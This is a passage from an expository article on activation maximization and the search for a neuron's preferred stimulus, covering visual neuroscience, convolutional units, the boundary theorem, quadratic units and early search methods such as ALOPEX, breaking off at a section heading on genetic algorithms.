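# Activation maximization and the search for a neuron's preferred stimulus

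## Receptive fields, tuning curves and artificial units

Activation maximization is a technique for studying a trained artificial neural network by computing an input, usually an image, that makes the output of one element as large as possible. Researchers then study the image for clues about what the element does. The idea comes from neuroscience, where physiologists have long described a cell in the brain's visual system by the picture that makes it fire most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the technique, begins with that older practice. More recently, physiologists have in turn used artificial networks to make images that drive neurons in monkeys.

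### Spikes and firing rates

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. In a spike, the voltage across the cell's membrane swings by about 100 millivolts for about a thousandth of a second, according to the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (Dayan and Abbott, 2000). Spikes look much alike, so researchers usually ignore their shape and record only when each one occurs. To do this, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the brain until its tip lies just outside a cell's membrane, where each spike appears as a voltage change of about 0.1 millivolts.

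The simplest measure of response is the spike-count rate, r = n/T, where n is the number of spikes and T is the length of the time window. In an experiment with images, the window usually opens a few tens of milliseconds after the image appears, because the signal takes that long to travel from the eye to the neuron. Six spikes in a 100-millisecond window give a rate of 60 spikes per second, or 60 Hz. Because n is a whole number, a window of that length can only give multiples of 10 Hz. A shorter window tracks changes over time more closely but makes the steps between possible rates larger.

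If the experimenter shows the same image again, the spike count will probably differ. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, studied this variability in the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. There, the variance of the response across trials grows roughly in proportion to the mean. Spike counts are commonly approximated as a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean. Under this approximation, a cell that averages five spikes per image has a standard deviation of about 2.2 spikes, so three spikes on one trial and seven on the next would not be unusual. Physiologists therefore show each image repeatedly and average the counts. Twenty repeats reduce the standard error of that average to half a spike.

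Some of the variation arises because the animal's arousal and attention drift, and because even a small shift of gaze can change what falls on the receptors, as *Identification of interacting neural populations* points out. Shifts of gaze cannot explain all of it, since the variation persists in anaesthetized cats with paralysed muscles. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* describes 154 neurons from such cats, some of which responded to a repeated film clip in much the same way each time, while others did not.

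The neurons themselves are fairly reliable. Carandini recorded the voltage inside V1 cells and found that it varied only modestly from trial to trial. In one cell, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold over the whole range of responses, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold. The firing threshold accounts for most of the difference. A cell fires only when its voltage passes a certain level, and many stimuli bring the average voltage barely up to that level, so a small fluctuation can separate a trial with no spikes from a trial with many. Carandini modelled the threshold with a function that is zero below a certain input and increases beyond that point, which is nearly the same function that artificial networks use.

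### Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cat cortex

The receptive field of a visual cell is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can influence the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) use this definition in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, but the term is older. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts how the physiologist Charles Sherrington applied it to the patch of skin where a touch could set off a reflex, and how Keffer Hartline extended it to the retina. Stephen Kuffler then found that the cells whose fibres leave the cat's eye have round receptive fields, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects. In an "on-centre" cell, light on the centre raises the firing and light on the surround lowers it.

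In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried to map cells in the cortex with the same small spots that Kuffler had used. For about a month, the cells barely responded. Hubel (1981) recounted in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, that they had recorded from one cell for several hours without a clear response when it suddenly fired a long burst as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

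By 1962 they had recorded from 303 cells in 40 cats and sorted them into two kinds. They called 233 of them simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, with straight borders between them. For a common type, the best stationary stimulus is a slit of light that just fills the central excitatory strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. Light over the whole field did little or nothing, because the two kinds of strip cancelled each other. With a map of the strips in hand, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a new shape. (They studied half of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and allowed that some of those might have turned out otherwise on closer study.)

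The remaining 70 cells were complex. They were just as selective for orientation as simple cells, but a line at the preferred orientation worked almost anywhere in the receptive field. One cell responded to vertical edges across a region 16 degrees wide. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position, so that a line anywhere in the larger field will excite at least one of them.

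Complex cells also required a different method. Spots gave no usable map from which to work out the best stimulus, so Hubel and Wiesel had to try one shape after another. For some cells, it took several hours to find the receptive field and the best stimulus. They warned that this kind of search could make the best stimulus seem more or less complicated than it really was. The equipment also limited the search. One cell responded weakly or not at all to every form they projected on the screen, but fired strongly when they stuck a piece of black tape on it. The projector scattered too much light to produce a bar that dark, so they would have misidentified the cell's best stimulus if they had used only the projector.

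A tuning curve gives a fuller description than a single best stimulus. It plots a cell's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. Dayan and Abbott fit one to measurements from a cell in cat V1, with the orientation s of a bar of light as the property:

f(s) = r_max · exp(−(s − s_max)² / 2σ²)

Here s_max is the preferred orientation, r_max is the rate at that orientation, and σ sets the width of the curve. For this cell r_max was 52 Hz and σ was 14.7 degrees, so a bar 15 degrees away from the preferred orientation should produce about 31 Hz, and one 30 degrees away about 7 Hz. This rate declines more gently than Hubel and Wiesel reported for most of their cells, but sharpness of tuning varies from cell to cell. The curve also covers only orientation. A bar also has a length, width, speed and contrast, and a tuning curve for one of these properties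 gives little information about the others.

### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

V1 is the first stage of the ventral stream, a chain of areas that continues through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) review the evidence that this chain supports object recognition in primates. Damage near its start blinds part of the visual field, while damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart. The brain takes less than 200 milliseconds to process an image well enough to recognize an object.

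Perry and Fallah (2014), in *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy*, summarize what drives cells at each stage. Many V1 cells respond to oriented edges and bars. V2 cells also respond to edges that a pattern implies, and some fire differently depending on which side of an edge belongs to the object. V4 has cells that respond to angles and curves, and to colour as the viewer perceives it. IT cells respond to complex shapes, to combinations of shape with colour or texture, and in some cases to faces or hands, and they do so over a wide range of positions and sizes.

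Along the way, cells come to depend on more elaborate combinations of features and to tolerate larger changes in where and how those features appear. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared V4 with IT and found both increases. Tolerance is necessary because an object almost never casts the same image on the retina twice.

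Cells in IT, at the top of the hierarchy, are broadly tuned rather than each firing for a single object, as DiCarlo and Rust (2013) stress in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, and the gains in selectivity and tolerance offset each other. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that researchers can still decode a simple feature, the orientation of a stimulus, from activity in macaque IT. How the brain builds complex receptive fields from simpler ones is still unknown, as Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024) note in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*.

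Single cells in later areas such as IT are hard to characterize because nobody knows in advance which properties to vary. In V1, by contrast, the experimenter can guess that orientation matters, rotate a bar through 180 degrees and plot the cell's response. DiCarlo and colleagues call single cells in the higher areas heterogeneous and hard to understand, and argue for studying whole populations instead.

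### Units, channels and gradients

A convolutional network is a program that processes an image in a series of layers. Its design owes something to simple and complex cells, as Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) explain in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes a small patch of the layer below, multiplies each value x in it by a weight w, adds the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero:

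a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. The weights form the unit's filter.

A small filter can respond like a simple cell. Suppose a filter has three rows of weights, each reading −1, 2, −1, with b set to zero, and bright and dark pixels count as 1 and 0. A bright vertical line through the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the line moves one column to the side, the sum is −3, which the rectifier turns into 0. A horizontal line in any row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and a uniformly bright patch also gives 0. Hubel observed the same pattern in simple cells, which responded neither to diffuse light nor to a line at right angles to the best one.

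The network applies the same filter at every position in the image, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. A layer has many channels, each with its own filter. Researchers may study the element at one position or treat the whole channel as the unit, for instance by averaging its activations. Many networks also include pooling layers, which can keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. With pooling, the vertical line in the example can shift by a column without changing the output of 6, much as in a complex cell. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, because a three-by-three filter applied to the output of another three-by-three filter depends on a five-by-five patch of the image.

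The last layer of an image classifier has one unit for each category. In CaffeNet, the network that Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their illustrations, that layer has 1,000 units. Training adjusts the weights until the network assigns most training images to the right category, but nobody specifies what the units in the intermediate layers should respond to. Early layers commonly end up with filters for oriented edges and later ones with detectors of more complex patterns, but researchers have to find out what any particular unit responds to.

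The most useful tool for doing so is the gradient. The gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels lists the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel value increases. For the small filter above, the gradient is the set of weights as long as the sum is positive, so brightening a middle pixel by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2, and brightening a side pixel by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. When the sum is negative, the rectifier holds the output at zero, and the gradient is zero too. For a unit many layers up, the computer finds the gradient by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule, and the result depends on the current image. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights, but activation maximization keeps them fixed and changes the image.

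### A neuron and a unit side by side

Researchers disagree about how closely networks resemble brains. Celeghin and colleagues report that early layers predict activity in V1 well, as middle layers do for V4 and late layers for IT. They also report that networks rely more on texture than people do and make mistakes on different images. For someone who wants to know what drives a single cell, though, the differences in experimental access to artificial units and neurons matter more.

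A unit with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, and a researcher can run millions of images through the network. A neuron's spike count varies even when the same image is repeated. Neurons also adapt, so the response to one image can depend on what came before it. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, for example, soon stopped firing to a line that stood still. Recording time also limits how many images a researcher can show a neuron. Hubel and Wiesel observed most of their cells for an hour or two, and a few for as long as nine.

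Artificial units differ most from neurons in how easily an experimenter can obtain the gradient. CaffeNet takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 values, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. Experimenters do not know the strengths of the connections that lead to a neuron, so they cannot compute its gradient this way. In principle they could change one value at a time and count spikes. At ten images a second, this would take more than four hours, or three and a half days with twenty repeats of each image. The effect of each change would also be too small to distinguish from noise, so physiologists have had to search in other ways.

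Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning start from much the same position. They have a neuron or artificial unit whose role is unknown, and far more possible images than they could test. They want to find out which input activates it most and what they can learn from that input.

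## What a preferred stimulus is

The preferred stimulus of a neuron or unit is the stimulus, among those allowed, that gives it its largest response. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write this as

x* = argmax f(x), for x in X

Here x is the list of numbers that describes a stimulus, such as the brightness of each pixel, and f(x) is the neuron's average response to that stimulus. X is the allowed set, which contains the stimuli the experimenter searches over. "Argmax" means the x at which f is largest, not the largest value of f.

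Neurons adapt, so f can shift during an experiment, partly because of the stimuli the experimenter has chosen. DiMattina and Zhang conclude that a neuron's best stimulus may be well defined only for a given history of stimuli and responses.

### The allowed set

Suppose a unit's response to two pixels, a and b, is 3a + 4b, with pixel values measured from mid-grey. If the energy of the image, a² + b², may not exceed 1, the allowed images form a disc of radius 1. The response rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), which meets the edge of the disc at (0.6, 0.8), where the response is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If instead each pixel may reach 1 regardless of the other, the best stimulus is (1, 1), because both weights are positive, and the response is 7.

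Under the energy limit, the unit's preferred stimulus has the same proportions as its weights. Under the pixel limits, it depends only on their signs, so a unit with response 3a + 400b would have the same preferred stimulus. The two limits have the same effects on the filter for vertical lines in the previous section, which has rows of −1, 2, −1. If each pixel can range from black to white, the filter's best image is a white column between two black ones. At fixed energy, the side columns are half as far from grey as the middle one.

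Many neurons fire more whenever contrast rises, so physiologists often hold energy or contrast constant to compare patterns. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) point out in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* that the choice between the two can matter. A striped grating can spread over a larger area at full strength if contrast is fixed, but it has to fade as it grows if energy is fixed.

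The allowed set can also be a finite collection of pictures. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin, a detailed model fitted to predict the neurons' responses. The photographs were first given equal energy within each neuron's receptive field, so that contrast could not determine which one ranked highest. Such a search can only return a photograph from the collection, even if the neuron would respond more to a pattern that none of them contains. Hubel and Wiesel had the same problem with their projector, and they enlarged the allowed set when they stuck black tape on the screen.

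An image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, also limits which images a search can find. In *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the responses of the same recorded site in a macaque's brain to guide two searches at once, one through images from the generator BigGAN and the other through images from DeePSim. BigGAN's numbers control an object's identity and properties such as its pose, while DeePSim's control local patterns. According to the study's preprint, *Neural Dynamics of Object Manifold Alignment in the Ventral Stream*, V1 neurons aligned best with DeePSim, and neurons in posterior IT aligned well with both. A neuron can therefore have a different preferred stimulus for each generator.

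### Peaks, ridges and saddles

Even with the allowed set settled, there may be no single best stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang distinguish three shapes that the response can take around a stimulus x₀. Simple formulas for two pixels illustrate them, with x₀ at (0, 0):

- **Peak:** the response is 10 − a² − b². Any change to either pixel lowers it.
- **Ridge:** the response is 10 − a². The unit is insensitive to b, so every stimulus with a = 0 is equally good.
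- **Saddle:** the response is 10 − a² + b². Changing a lowers the response, while changing b raises it.

An experimenter who varies only a could mistake the saddle for a maximum. The tuning curve would peak at x₀, although better stimuli lie on either side of x₀ in the direction of b.

Every tuning curve has this limitation, because it is a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, took such slices by using a generator to smoothly vary images that strongly activated a neuron. They found bell-shaped tuning around the peaks, which is good evidence about the directions they explored. But nobody can test every image. A grid of only 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. DiMattina and Zhang therefore hold that, without prior knowledge of the neuron, no experiment can prove that a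 stimulus is the best of all.

Complex cells have ridges. In a common simplified model, a complex cell's response is a² + b², where a and b measure how much the image contains of two gratings with the same orientation, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. For simplicity, let a and b be two pixels, add a third pixel c that the cell ignores, and fix the energy so that a² + b² + c² = 1. Energy in c doesn't increase the response, so the best stimuli have c = 0 and a² + b² = 1. These stimuli form a circle, and each gives a response of 1. Two searches from different starting points might end at (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and both answers would be right. With gratings in place of pixels, moving around the circle shifts the stripes sideways, which matches the tolerance for position that Hubel and Wiesel observed.

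Some experimenters therefore look for all the stimuli that give one chosen response, which together form an iso-response surface. Its shape shows how the cell combines its inputs. For the unit with response 3a + 4b, the stimuli that give a response of 5 lie on a straight line, while for a² + b² they lie on a curve. DiMattina and Zhang describe an experiment that mapped such surfaces for V1 neurons, with signals from the eye's three types of colour receptor as the inputs. About half the neurons had flat surfaces, as simple addition would produce. The others had curved surfaces, including cup shapes that indicated sensitivity to a narrow range of colours. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) extended the approach to V4 and posterior IT, again using a generator to vary the images.

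### The boundary theorem

For one class of networks, a theorem that DiMattina and Zhang present rules out an isolated peak in the interior of the allowed set. The network must consist of successive layers and meet three conditions:

- **Increasing gain functions:** each neuron's output rises whenever its total input rises.
- **Convergent layers:** no layer has more neurons than the one before it.
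- **Nondegenerate weights:** the weights between two layers contain no redundancy, so that no neuron's total input is just a weighted sum of the total inputs of others in its layer.

The reason is that the gradient with respect to the pixels always has at least one nonzero entry. The chain rule computes this gradient backwards from the output, starting with a single nonzero number. At each layer, it multiplies every entry in a list by the slope of the corresponding neuron's gain function. These slopes are positive, so nonzero entries stay nonzero. It then uses the weights to convert the list into one of equal or greater length for the layer below. Because the weights are nondegenerate, the new list also has at least one nonzero entry, and the same holds at every layer down to the pixels.

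The experimenter can change a stimulus in the interior of X slightly in any direction without leaving X. A small step along the gradient raises the response, so the maximum must lie on the boundary, as both answers did for the unit with response 3a + 4b.

If only energy is limited, the images on the boundary have the greatest permitted energy, so the preferred stimulus has the highest contrast available. This fits the many neurons in vision, hearing and touch whose firing rises steadily with stimulus strength. It also means that an experimenter doesn't need to test weaker versions of each pattern. This saves less testing if each pixel has its own limit, because an image is on the boundary as soon as one pixel reaches its limit.

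DiMattina and Zhang argue that the condition on layer widths can hold in the brain, although later stages often have more neurons than earlier ones. Only the functional network that leads to the recorded neuron matters, and it can narrow while the whole system widens. The theorem applies only when x describes the activity of the input units, such as pixel brightness. A peak in an orientation tuning curve is consistent with the theorem because rotating a bar traces a curved path through the space of pixel values, and the response can rise and fall along that path.

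Going from one input to two neurons can be enough to create an isolated peak in a network's response. In a small example, one pixel x feeds two neurons with the increasing gain function 2ᵘ, one of which receives x and the other −x. An output neuron subtracts both results from 10, so its response is 10 − 2ˣ − 2⁻ˣ. This response peaks at 8 when x = 0 and falls to 7.5 at x = 1 and x = −1.

Artificial networks often break the other conditions too. Rectifiers, for example, can make the gradient vanish, but this does less damage than it might seem. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) studied fully connected layered networks, including those with rectifiers, in which no hidden layer is wider than the input. He proved that each connected piece of the set of inputs sharing an output extends to infinity. Roughly, he replaced the rectifier with a nearly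 identical function that never gives the same output twice. All the layers before the last then bend and stretch the input space without folding it, and the last layer cuts the result with flat slices. Each slice runs out to the edge, so the corresponding set of inputs is unbounded. This rules out an isolated peak, which would need closed contours around it. If the allowed set of inputs is bounded, the best response may still occur on a plateau inside it, but that plateau reaches the boundary.

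Residual networks, or ResNets, remove that limit with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, Lin and Jegelka (2018) trained networks to separate points in a disc of radius 1 from points in a surrounding ring between radii 2 and 3. Ordinary networks with two neurons per layer did not enclose the disc at any depth tested, but residual networks with one neuron per hidden layer enclosed it when they had two or more hidden layers. Lin and Jegelka also prove that such residual networks can approximate any integrable function if they are deep enough.

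Some newer networks also use gain functions that do not always increase. One is the GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes as non-monotonic. It multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, so raising u from −3 to −1 lowers the output from about −0.004 to −0.16. The largest model in *DINOv3* (2025), a vision network with 6.7 billion parameters, departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 colour values, and represents each patch with 4,096 numbers. Its blocks have skip connections and widen to 8,192 hidden units. There the network multiplies pairs of weighted sums, so raising one sum lowers the product if the other is negative. A unit in such a network may, but need not, have an isolated peak well inside the allowed set.

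### Quadratic units

Quadratic units are complicated enough to resemble complex cells and simple enough for exact analysis. Berkes and Wiskott write the response as

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + wᵀx + c

The term wᵀx is a weighted sum of pixels, and c is a constant. The term ½xᵀHx adds weighted products of pairs of pixels, with the weights in a symmetric table H. The model cell with response a² + b² is of this kind.

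Berkes and Wiskott look for the best stimulus x at a fixed energy r², so x must lie on a sphere of radius r. At the best stimulus, the gradient of the response must be perpendicular to the sphere, since otherwise a small move along the sphere would raise the response. Therefore Hx + w = λx for some unknown number λ, and a computer can usually find the solution by searching over λ alone.

Changing r can change the preferred pattern as well as its contrast. For a unit with response a² + b, substituting a² = r² − b² gives r² − b² + b, which is largest at b = 0.5. If r is 5, the best stimuli are about (4.97, 0.5) and (−4.97, 0.5), with nearly all the energy in pixel a. If r is 0.5, the best stimulus is (0, 0.5), and pixel a stays grey. In general, the weighted sum dominates at low energy and the products dominate at high energy. Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average for the unit's inputs,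 so that the result is comparable to a typical image.

They tested the method on units learned from 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images. The learning procedure, slow feature analysis, favours outputs that change slowly as the patch moves, turns or zooms. Nearly all the best stimuli looked like Gabor patches, gratings that fade out towards the edges, which agrees with recordings from V1.

The next step was to find changes that a unit tolerates. An exact definition of tolerance turns out to be useless here. At an isolated maximum, every change lowers the response, while at almost any other point on the sphere there are countless changes that leave it the same, most of them with no simple interpretation. Berkes and Wiskott instead start at the best stimulus and look for the directions in which the response falls most slowly. They move along great circles, so that the energy stays constant:

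x(α) = cos(α) · x* + sin(α) · r · d

Here d is a unit vector perpendicular to x*, and α is the angle travelled from x*. For the complex cell with response a² + b², moving from (1, 0, 0) towards the b axis keeps the response at 1. Moving towards the c axis instead gives a response of cos²(α), which falls to 0.75 at 30 degrees.

One of the learned units still gave 99.6% of its maximum response after a 90-degree move on the sphere of images that shifted the stripes of its grating. A move in another direction changed the orientation of the stripes, and the response fell below 80% at 55 degrees. These angles are distances on the sphere and do not measure how far the stripes turned. To check that such tolerance was more than chance, Berkes and Wiskott compared the units with random quadratic functions that had the same average output and variance. Of the 50 units, 46 had at least three directions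 in which the response fell unusually slowly. Other directions changed position, size or curvature, and the directions together give a much better idea of a unit than the best stimulus alone.

A quadratic unit can also peak inside the sphere, as 10 − a² − b² does. The boundary theorem does not apply because squaring is not an increasing function (−2 and 2 both square to 4).

### Average, informative and signalled stimuli

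The preferred stimulus can differ from the typical stimulus that makes a cell fire, though people sometimes treat them as the same. Physiologists can estimate the typical stimulus by showing a long series of random patterns and averaging those that came just before a spike. If the patterns favour no direction and a cell's firing rises with 3a + 4b, the average has a and b in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the preferred stimulus at fixed energy. For the complex cell, opposite patterns, such as (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), are equally effective and cancel out, so the average is a uniform grey, to which the cell does not respond.

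Berkes and Wiskott warn that the preferred stimulus may also lie in a region of image space that natural inputs rarely reach, in which case other stimuli account for most of the cell's activity. A response far above the normal range would be a sign of this. They still consider optimal stimuli "extremely informative in practice", but incomplete as a description of what a cell detects.

The most informative stimulus is usually different again, because it depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. The cat V1 cell in the previous section fired at 52 Hz to a bar at its preferred orientation. Turning the bar two degrees from there changes the rate by about 0.5 Hz, but the same turn starting 15 degrees away changes it by about 4 Hz. Small rotations are therefore easiest to detect from the cell's firing at an orientation where it fires well below its maximum.

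Knowing f is not enough to tell what a cell signals to the rest of the brain. In ordinary life, the kind of line that drove Hubel and Wiesel's cell might come from the edge of an object, a crease or a shadow. Which of these the cell helps an animal see depends on what usually produces such lines and on how other cells use the signal, and f doesn't describe either.

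## Searching primate visual cortex before deep networks

An experimenter looking for a neuron's preferred stimulus has to choose which images to show, because there isn't time to show them all. If each property of a stimulus has ten settings, three properties give 1,000 combinations, which take about 17 minutes to show at one per second. Six properties give a million combinations, which take more than 11 days. This is the curse of dimensionality, as DiMattina and Zhang point out. In the decades before deep networks, physiologists tried hand-picked objects, simplified objects, random patterns and, eventually, computer programs that used the neuron's responses to choose the next images.

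### Hand-picked objects

*Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition* notes that the bars and edges that drive V1 cells are far less effective in IT. In a 1972 paper on recordings from macaque IT, Charles Gross, Carlos Eduardo Rocha-Miranda and David Bender described a cell that had not responded to any pattern of light they tried, then fired vigorously when they waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next 12 hours showing it paper cutouts and ranked these by the response. The ranking matched how much each cutout looked, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and not any simple physical property.

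In 1982, David Perrett, Edmund Rolls and Woodburn Caan reported recordings from 497 cells in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove beside IT. At least 48 of the cells responded two to ten times as strongly to faces as to gratings, simple shapes or other objects. The researchers also covered parts of the face, or showed the eyes, mouth or hair alone, and found that different cells depended on different parts. Several cells responded less when the features were jumbled. These controls matter because a face differs from a grating in many ways, any of which might drive the cell.

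Hand-picking stimuli works when the experimenter guesses well. Hands and faces are important to monkeys, so they were reasonable to try, although the hand turned up by accident. A cell that preferred something nobody had tested would have seemed unresponsive. Later researchers reduced the guesswork by using brain scans to find patches of macaque cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. They then lowered electrodes into those patches, already knowing which kind of image to vary.

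### Tanaka's reduction method

Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues first showed an IT cell a large collection of objects, many of them three-dimensional models, and chose the one that drove it most strongly. They then made an image of that object and simplified it in small steps, for example by removing a part, flattening the texture or replacing an outline with a geometric shape. They kept each change if the cell fired about as strongly as before and undid it if the response fell. When any further simplification weakened the response, they called what remained the cell's critical feature.

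In one published example, the object that drove the cell most strongly was the head of a toy tiger seen from above, and the critical feature was a white square with two black shapes on it. The cell stopped responding if either the square or the black shapes were missing. An experimenter would probably not have included that figure in a starting set of stimuli.

Tanaka (2017), in the keynote abstract *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, summarizes the main finding that single cells in inferotemporal (IT) cortex respond selectively to moderately complex features, which experimenters can define in physical terms without naming an object category. Cells that respond to similar features lie close together in columns. Perry and Fallah add that the features become more complex from the back of IT to the front.

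To study how inferior temporal cortex (IT) represents categories such as faces or fruit, Tanaka's group recorded the responses of 674 cells in two monkeys to the same 1,084 object images, testing one or two cells at a time over several months. Two objects from the same category tended to produce similar patterns of activity across the 674 cells. The group also recorded about 50 cells in a small region of IT. Most pairs of these cells responded most strongly to the same categories, but the cells in some pairs responded to different members of a shared category. A cell's critical feature may therefore describe that cell well but reveal little about what it contributes alongside its neighbours.

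A more basic weakness of the method is that its result can depend on the order of simplification. Suppose an object has parts A, B and C, and a cell responds fully either to A and B together or to C alone. An experimenter who removes C first sees no change, then finds that removing either A or B eliminates the response, and concludes that the critical feature is A with B. Another experimenter removes A first and also sees no change, because C is still there. This experimenter can then remove B too, and concludes that the critical feature is C. The result can also depend on the starting object, since both experimenters would have reported A with B if the object had lacked C.

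A critical feature is the simplest image, among those the experimenter tried, that keeps the response high. This also makes it different from a preferred stimulus. Simplifying an object can raise the response by removing something that suppressed the cell, but it cannot add a feature that the object lacked.

In *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018) raised another objection, that the method gives only a qualitative description. A description such as "a white square with two black shapes" does not predict how strongly a cell will respond to a photograph of a dog. They therefore did most of the search by computer. They showed monkeys 104 objects and recorded from face-selective sites in IT. After filtering the objects and fragments of natural images for local orientation and colour, the computer compared each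 object with 560,000 candidate features from the fragments. For each site, it chose the fragment whose similarity to the objects correlated best with the site's responses.

The average correlation was 0.68, so the chosen fragments explained about 45% of the variation in responses. With so many candidates, some fragment was bound to fit well by chance, so Owaki and colleagues also chose fragments using 500 objects and then predicted the responses to 500 others. The average correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.53, which suggests that chance accounted for little of the fit. Each response was an average over 8 or 15 recordings at different depths in the cortex, so these results apply to small clusters of cells.

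### Averaging random patterns

Experimenters can avoid choosing objects by showing random patterns, such as grids of black and white squares. They then average the patterns that came just before a spike to get the spike-triggered average. This method works well for cells that add up their inputs, but it can fail completely for cells that square them, such as the model complex cell.

An example with two pixels shows why. Let the pixels a and b each be 1 (white) or −1 (black), with all four patterns equally common. One cell fires at a rate of 3a + 4b + 7, where the 7 keeps the rate from going below zero. A second cell fires at (3a + 4b)².

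| Pattern (a, b) | Adding cell | Squaring cell |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 14 | 49 |
| (1, −1) | 6 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 49 |

For the adding cell, the average of a, weighted by the number of spikes, is (14 + 6 − 8 − 0)/28, or about 0.43. The average of b is (14 − 6 + 8 − 0)/28, or about 0.57. These are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the average recovers the cell's filter. For the squaring cell, the average of a is (49 + 1 − 1 − 49)/100 = 0, and so is the average of b. The squaring cell's averages are zero for any number of pixels if the noise is symmetric, meaning that each pattern is as common as its negative.

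The average of the product ab, however, is (49 − 1 − 1 + 49)/100 = 0.96, which shows that the squaring cell fires most when both pixels have the same sign. Spike-triggered covariance extends this calculation to every pair of pixels. But a patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 80,200 products to average, counting each pixel's product with itself, and many cells combine their inputs in more complicated ways than squaring. Random squares also almost never form anything like a hand or a face, so an IT cell that responds only to such shapes may produce too few spikes to average.

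### ALOPEX

A search can use its limited time better if each response influences the choice of the next stimulus. Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou developed an early procedure of this kind in the 1970s for cells in the frog's visual tectum, the main visual centre of its midbrain. They called it ALOPEX, short for "Algorithm of Pattern Extraction".

ALOPEX makes small random changes to the whole pattern and measures how the cell's firing changes. For each pixel, it correlates the changes in brightness with the changes in firing. It brightens the pixel if the cell tends to fire more when that pixel gets brighter, and darkens it if the cell tends to fire less. It then repeats the process from the new pattern.

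An experimenter can find the direction of the gradient of a cell's response without knowing anything about the cell's connections. For example, a cell might respond to pixels a and b with 3a + 4b, and the experimenter might raise or lower each pixel by 0.1. Raising both pixels adds 0.7 to the response, and lowering both subtracts 0.7. Raising a and lowering b subtracts 0.1, and the reverse adds 0.1. Multiplying each change in a by the change in response, and averaging over the four cases, gives 0.03. The same calculation for b gives 0.04. These averages are in the ratio 3 to 4, so they point along the gradient.

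This is more efficient than testing one pixel at a time because every presentation gives some information about every pixel. But the random changes to other pixels also add noise, so a large image still needs many presentations.

ALOPEX also works on the squaring cell, provided the search does not start at uniform grey, where the gradient is zero. At a = b = 0.1, the gradient of (3a + 4b)² is (4.2, 5.6), again in the ratio 3 to 4. If the search starts at a = b = −0.1, it climbs towards the opposite pattern, which drives the cell equally well. A search that follows the responses settles on one of these two patterns, whereas the spike-triggered average mixes them.

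DiMattina and Zhang describe later experiments with related methods in V1 and auditory cortex. The experiments found orientation selectivity in V1 cells and, in auditory cortex, inhibitory sidebands, which are ranges of sound frequency that suppress a cell. Both properties were already known, so the experiments were a useful test of the method but revealed little new about the cells.

### Genetic algorithms for shape

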